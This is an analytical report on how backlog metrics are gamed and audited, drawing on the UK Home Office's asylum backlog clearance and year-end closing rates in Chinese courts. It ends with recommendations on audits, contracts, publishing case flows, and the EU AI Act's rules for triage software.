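Auditors should also look for queues that have no target. Between July 2022 and October 2023, the Home Office's safeguarding team received 14,695 referrals about asylum claimants at low risk of suicide or self-harm. By November 2023, staff had read 7,710 of these without making the required contact with the claimant's doctor. One employee described writing to doctors to apologise for passing on a threat of self-harm a year late. Neither the missed contacts nor such delays affected the asylum backlog figure.

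### How older asylum claims left the UK backlog

In December 2022 the British government promised to clear its backlog of "legacy" asylum claims, meaning those made before 28 June 2022 that had not yet had a first decision. There were 92,601 of them in November 2022. On 2 January 2024 the Prime Minister announced that the government had cleared the backlog, although 4,537 of the claims were still undecided.

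The Home Office called the remaining claims "hard cases", which typically involved disputed ages, serious medical problems or suspected criminal convictions. In reply to an MP's complaint, Chote (2024), then chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote that most people would take "cleared" to mean that nothing was left. Chote added that there might be a perfectly good case for leaving such claims out of a one-year target, but that the government hadn't made that case when it set the target.

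The definition had already excluded newer claims. Their number rose from 85,505 to 91,350 in the last three months of 2023, The Press and Journal reported. A date limit is a reasonable way to make sure old cases get attention, and an ageing rule has the same purpose. The date limit becomes misleading when the public hears only about the part of the backlog it covers.

Officials also took claims out of the asylum queue if the person had travelled through a safe country, while they considered sending that person elsewhere. They referred 28,560 people to this process in the year to June 2023 and later returned 72% of them to the asylum queue, after five months on average. By October 2023 the government had removed two people from the country under these rules. The policy was meant to remove people, not to improve the figures, but claims held in this process were no closer to a decision.

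Withdrawals had a larger effect. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2023) explains that a withdrawal removes a claim from the backlog without a decision on whether the person needs protection. New rules in August 2023 let officials treat more claims as withdrawn. Withdrawals rose from 5,255 in 2022 to 24,027 in 2023, according to The Press and Journal. The Home Office, not the applicant, withdrew the claim in 79% of the 2023 cases.

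Some people leave the country or stop replying, and keeping their files open would make the backlog look worse than it is. The Home Office's own review in February 2023 shows why the reason for a withdrawal matters. Reviewers were satisfied with 25 of the 26 withdrawals that applicants requested, but only 21 of the 49 that officials made. In four of the 49, staff had produced the invitation to an interview and the letter about missing it on the same day. Staff told inspectors that managers had instructed them to do this when they had no address for the person.

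If the same failure rate applied to all withdrawals officials made in 2023, about 10,800 would have been unsatisfactory. This estimate is very rough, because the review was small and a faulty procedure doesn't prove that the applicant would have turned up. Managers told Neal's inspectors that withdrawing claims was "kicking the can down the road", since people could re-enter the system later.

The operation on Albanian claims relied most on withdrawals, which made up 62% of its 15,955 outcomes between January and November 2023. A consultant told inspectors that at its peak it produced 1,000 outcomes a week, of which only about 100 were decisions on the substance of a claim. Counting outcomes instead of these decisions would have made the operation look about ten times as productive.

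Much of the fall in the backlog did come from real decisions. The Home Office made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022. A worthwhile fast track let staff grant asylum to over 13,000 adults from countries whose claims nearly always succeed, and left experienced staff more time for complex claims. The Home Office's *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) maintained that the department had sped up processing while protecting the integrity of the system.

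But staff had handled the easy claims first. One senior manager told inspectors, "We raced through all the easy cases", and thought that working in date order might have cleared the backlog sooner.

Many of the refusals then became appeals. The tribunal had 73,000 open asylum, protection and human rights cases in March 2025, almost five times as many as in 2019–20, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*. An appeal now takes about 60 weeks to reach a hearing, the legal news site EIN reports. Part of this queue was unavoidable, because people refused sooner also appeal sooner. A Home Office witness has since told MPs that clearing first decisions is "not the end in itself", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

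### Year-end closing rates in China

China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019) describes Chinese courts that gamed their closing rates by refusing to register new cases near the end of the year. Many local courts in China judge their staff by this rate, which is the share of assigned cases that a judge closes within the assessment period. Its denominator includes every case assigned to the judge, while the clearance rate's includes only new cases.

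A court judged by the share of each year's cases it closes has an incentive to put off registering cases that arrive in December. Suppose a judge has received 200 cases by the end of November and will have closed 180 of them by New Year, a rate of 90%. If 20 more arrive in December, too late to finish, the rate drops to 82%. If the court makes those 20 people come back in January, the rate stays at 90%. An auditor could detect this from a dip in registrations each December and a jump each January, but would need records of attempted filings to count the people who gave up.

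The Supreme People's Court's own appraisal system at that time had 31 indicators, including the share of cases that ended in mediation and the share that plaintiffs withdrew. A judge could therefore gain by persuading people to settle or drop a claim. China Justice Observer adds that some judges used coercion or inducements, though only rarely. It gives no figures for how many judges raised their rates in these ways.

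The incentive matters because mediation and withdrawal are common. In 2025, 47.4% of civil cases in Chinese courts ended in one or the other, up 7.3 percentage points from the year before, according to Huanqiu's *最高法:2025年全国法院民事调解撤诉率47.4%*. A freely agreed settlement can be better for both sides than a judgment. An auditor could distinguish free agreements from forced ones by interviewing a sample of plaintiffs and counting how many filed the same claim again.

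The number of cases open for more than a year also fell in 2024, by over a third, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025). A target for old cases should produce this kind of result, but its value depends on how those cases ended.

By October 2025 the Supreme People's Court was comparing some results with benchmarks. China Daily's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) reported that five indicators had exceeded expectations and seven were within "reasonable ranges". Ranges give courts less reason to game the figures than rankings do. In a ranking, a court at 97% gains by reaching 98% if its neighbour is at 97.5%. A court already within a range gains nothing from another point, though one just below the range still has a reason to turn people away in December.

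The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China released* (2025) reports that Chinese prosecutors' offices, which are separate from the courts, have dropped some assessments as unnecessary. In the courts, indicators still influence what judges do. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) reports one judge's account that courts give companies free legal advice, taking business from lawyers, because the courts have indicators for giving advice.

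### Keeping the measure away from those it judges

An office that scores its own work can raise its scores without doing better work. India's National Court Management System committee (NCMS) has proposed that each High Court score itself and the district courts below it. The committee could then rank the High Courts by score. Self-assessment is a good way for a court to find its weaknesses, but a ranking gives it a reason to hide them. The proposal is only advisory and includes a pilot with outside specialists, who could rescore a sample of courts and compare the results.

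The Home Office already has this difficulty with the quality of asylum decisions. It aims for at least 75% of decisions to get one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculated that 54% did so in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior staff also check the scorers' assessments, and found only 38% of them satisfactory.

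The department has also proposed relabelling decisions with the next two scores, which it used to call unsatisfactory, as "correct decisions with errors". A decision can contain an error and still reach the right result, but if the Home Office published only the share of correct decisions, that share would jump as soon as the label changed. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, the department's own specialists found that 37 lacked enough evidence. The auditor should therefore keep the old definitions and publish both series for several years.

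Those who set a target may also try to control the outcomes it counts. Caseworkers on the Albanian operation told inspectors they had orders not to issue any grants, even ones they had already written. Managers told the inspectors ministers had decided that no more than 2% of Albanian claims should succeed. Once a limit like that is set, the grant rate is useless as evidence about the claims.

An outside inspector needs independent access to the data and the power to publish. The Home Office sent Neal's team one dataset four times before it was correct, and one version contained 44,170 duplicate entries. The Home Secretary controls when the inspector's reports are published, and the 2021 report took 17 weeks to appear. The National Audit Office, by contrast, is independent of government and reports to Parliament.

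Even good inspection may change little unless someone with power over budgets or targets acts on the findings. The borders inspectorate found in 2021, 2023 and 2025 that pressure for output was harming quality. In July 2025 the Home Office raised its productivity targets again, while none of its main asylum units was meeting its quality target. In 2021 the department accepted a recommendation to publish a standard for how long decisions should take, but it still hadn't done so when Tuckett's team inspected.

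Judges need a different arrangement, because a ministry that grades them could influence their rulings. Betetto (2024), in *Guidelines on the evaluation of the quality of work of judges*, a draft written for CEPEJ, recommends that the evaluators be mainly other judges and that ministries take no part. An outside audit of the queue is compatible with this, because statisticians can check how long each type of case waits without giving an opinion on any judgment.

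### Checks that staff can't prepare for

If staff know which figures an auditor will use, they can improve those and neglect the rest. An auditor can avoid this by choosing some checks only after the quarter ends. One year the auditor might trace withdrawn cases, and the next year look at hard cases received in a particular week.

Secrecy is unfair if someone's pay or job depends on the result. In the draft, Betetto asks that the criteria for judging individuals be public and notes that picking files at random reduces cherry-picking. An office can publish what counts as good work but keep the choice of files secret until the check. It can use unannounced statistics to start an inquiry, but not to appraise anyone.

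Random checks have to be frequent enough to catch mishandled files. The Home Office aimed to review 3.5% of asylum decisions. At that rate, if a caseworker had mishandled 20 files, reviewers would have a 51% chance of picking at least one of them. By September 2023 the actual rate was 1.67%, which lowers the chance to 29%.

The sample also has to cover every way of closing a case. If reviewers never check one type of closure, staff under pressure can use it to meet their targets with little risk of being caught. Between November 2022 and October 2023, the Home Office's formal checks included only one withdrawn claim. A 3.5% sample of the withdrawals in 2023 would have contained about 840. A specialist unit said it checked all the withdrawals it made, but it had no oversight of those made by other units.

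No trial supports these particular rules, and too many checks can also do harm. Some asylum caseworkers had to report their output twice a day and also enter it in a separate tool, which they described as micromanagement. An auditor who samples existing records takes up little of a caseworker's time.

### Paying for software

A software supplier paid for each closed case would have the same reason as the office to favour easy ones. At £5 per closure, the supplier in the audit example would earn £5,000 in the first quarter and £6,000 in the second, an increase of 20%, even though the office completed less work in the second. The supplier may also control the training label and the cut-off, which would let it increase its income by changing the order of the queue.

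This argument rests on incentives, and evidence from actual contracts would be better. But the model by Holmstrom and Milgrom supports the same conclusion, since closures are much easier to count than care. A fixed fee avoids the problem, though it gives the supplier less reason to improve the product. The office could add payments for things it can check independently, such as keeping the system running or correcting errors by a deadline.

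The contract's other terms matter as much as the fee. They should let the office change the training label without the supplier's consent, keep every past ranking, and give auditors access to the scores. Without those rights, an office that discovered it was ranking people by how quickly their cases close might have to buy a new system to stop doing so.

### Publishing how cases leave the backlog

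A public account of the backlog should list every way cases enter and leave it. The following table does this for the second quarter of the audit example, when the office reported 1,200 closures.

| | Appeals |
|---|---|
| Open at the start | 1,500 |
| New appeals received | +1,000 |
| Old appeals reopened | +40 |
| Decided | −900 |
| Withdrawn by the appellant | −120 |
| Withdrawn by the office | −100 |
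| Moved to another queue | −80 |
| Open at the end | 1,340 |

The backlog, counted as all open appeals, fell by 160, but only because the office itself withdrew or moved 180 appeals without deciding them. If they had stayed, the backlog would have risen by 20. The office should publish the same table separately for hard cases, because it has the most reason to withdraw or move those.

The asylum case shows that publishing figures helps. The Home Office released the figure of 4,537 undecided claims along with the Prime Minister's announcement, which let MPs and journalists challenge the announcement within days. Chote welcomed the release but criticised its timing, because journalists had received the press statement a day earlier without the data. The rise in withdrawals was visible only because the published statistics counted them separately.

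Publishing one table can't stop a determined office from moving cases to a route that looks harmless. The National Audit Office therefore recommends a broad set of indicators for the asylum system, covering outcomes and quality as well as efficiency, with a yearly report to Parliament. A minister would find it much harder to game all of them at once.

### Challenging a low priority

People can correct an office's mistakes by reporting facts missing from its records, such as an eviction next week, but only if they know that the office has given them a low priority. Neal found that the Home Office hadn't told people when it was considering them for removal to Rwanda, so they learned of it only if they asked about their claims. Some had waited almost two years with no action. The Home Office replied in January 2024 that it had informed everyone in the group.

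In October 2023, less than three months before the deadline for the older claims, the Home Office published guidance that let claimants or their lawyers ask for priority in exceptional cases, such as those involving torture or suicidal thoughts. Lawyers and support groups said their earlier requests to prioritise vulnerable clients had failed, and they couldn't find out what criteria the department used.

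A route like this mostly helps people who have an adviser. In October 2023 the Home Office had a lawyer on record for 67% of adults with older claims, but only 28% of those with newer ones. An office can make the route fairer by telling each person in plain language which track their case is on, why, and when to expect a decision. It can also accept requests by phone and have a member of staff answer them within a week.

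The office can also use requests to find faults in the ranking. If a large share of successful requests come from people whose files share a feature, such as medical evidence in another language, the ranking probably handles that feature badly. The office should then correct the scores of everyone whose file has that feature, including those who never made a request.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they sort emergency patients, assess whether people are entitled to public benefits, help officials examine asylum claims, or help judges research and interpret facts and law. Software that only chooses which benefit appeal staff open first is not clearly on the list. The Act's preamble exempts purely administrative court tasks that don't affect how judges decide individual cases, so a court might well treat a scheduling tool as exempt.

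For high-risk systems, developers have to manage risks, check their training data, and design the software so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. Public bodies have to monitor the system, tell people that it is in use, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The logs would help an auditor re-create an old ranking. But an office could meet all these duties without measuring whether hard cases wait longer.

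The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. An office that buys a system now should require logs and auditor access in the contract, whichever date applies.

In the UK, government policy requires central departments and many of their agencies to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes what the tool is for, what data it uses, who oversees it and what risks it carries. A reader could learn from a good record that a triage tool predicts when cases will close. But the tool's owner writes the record and doesn't have to include waiting times for the people the tool ranks low.

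For judges, the most relevant standard is Betetto's draft, which went to CEPEJ's members for adoption in December 2024. It is guidance, and each country can keep its own system. It treats the clearance rate as an excellent indicator for a whole court system but a poor one for an individual judge. It also warns that relying heavily on efficiency may lead judges to focus on simpler cases and leave complex ones unresolved.

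The draft still allows evaluators to count closed cases, as long as they also consider the type and complexity of the cases and the quality of the reasoning. They should compare judges only with others who do similar work, and should not mark judges down for backlogs they couldn't control. A judge who misses a target should be able to explain why, and the evaluators should state whether they agree. If several judges explain that a certain type of case takes 15 hours when its case weight is based on ten, the court can see that the weight needs to change.
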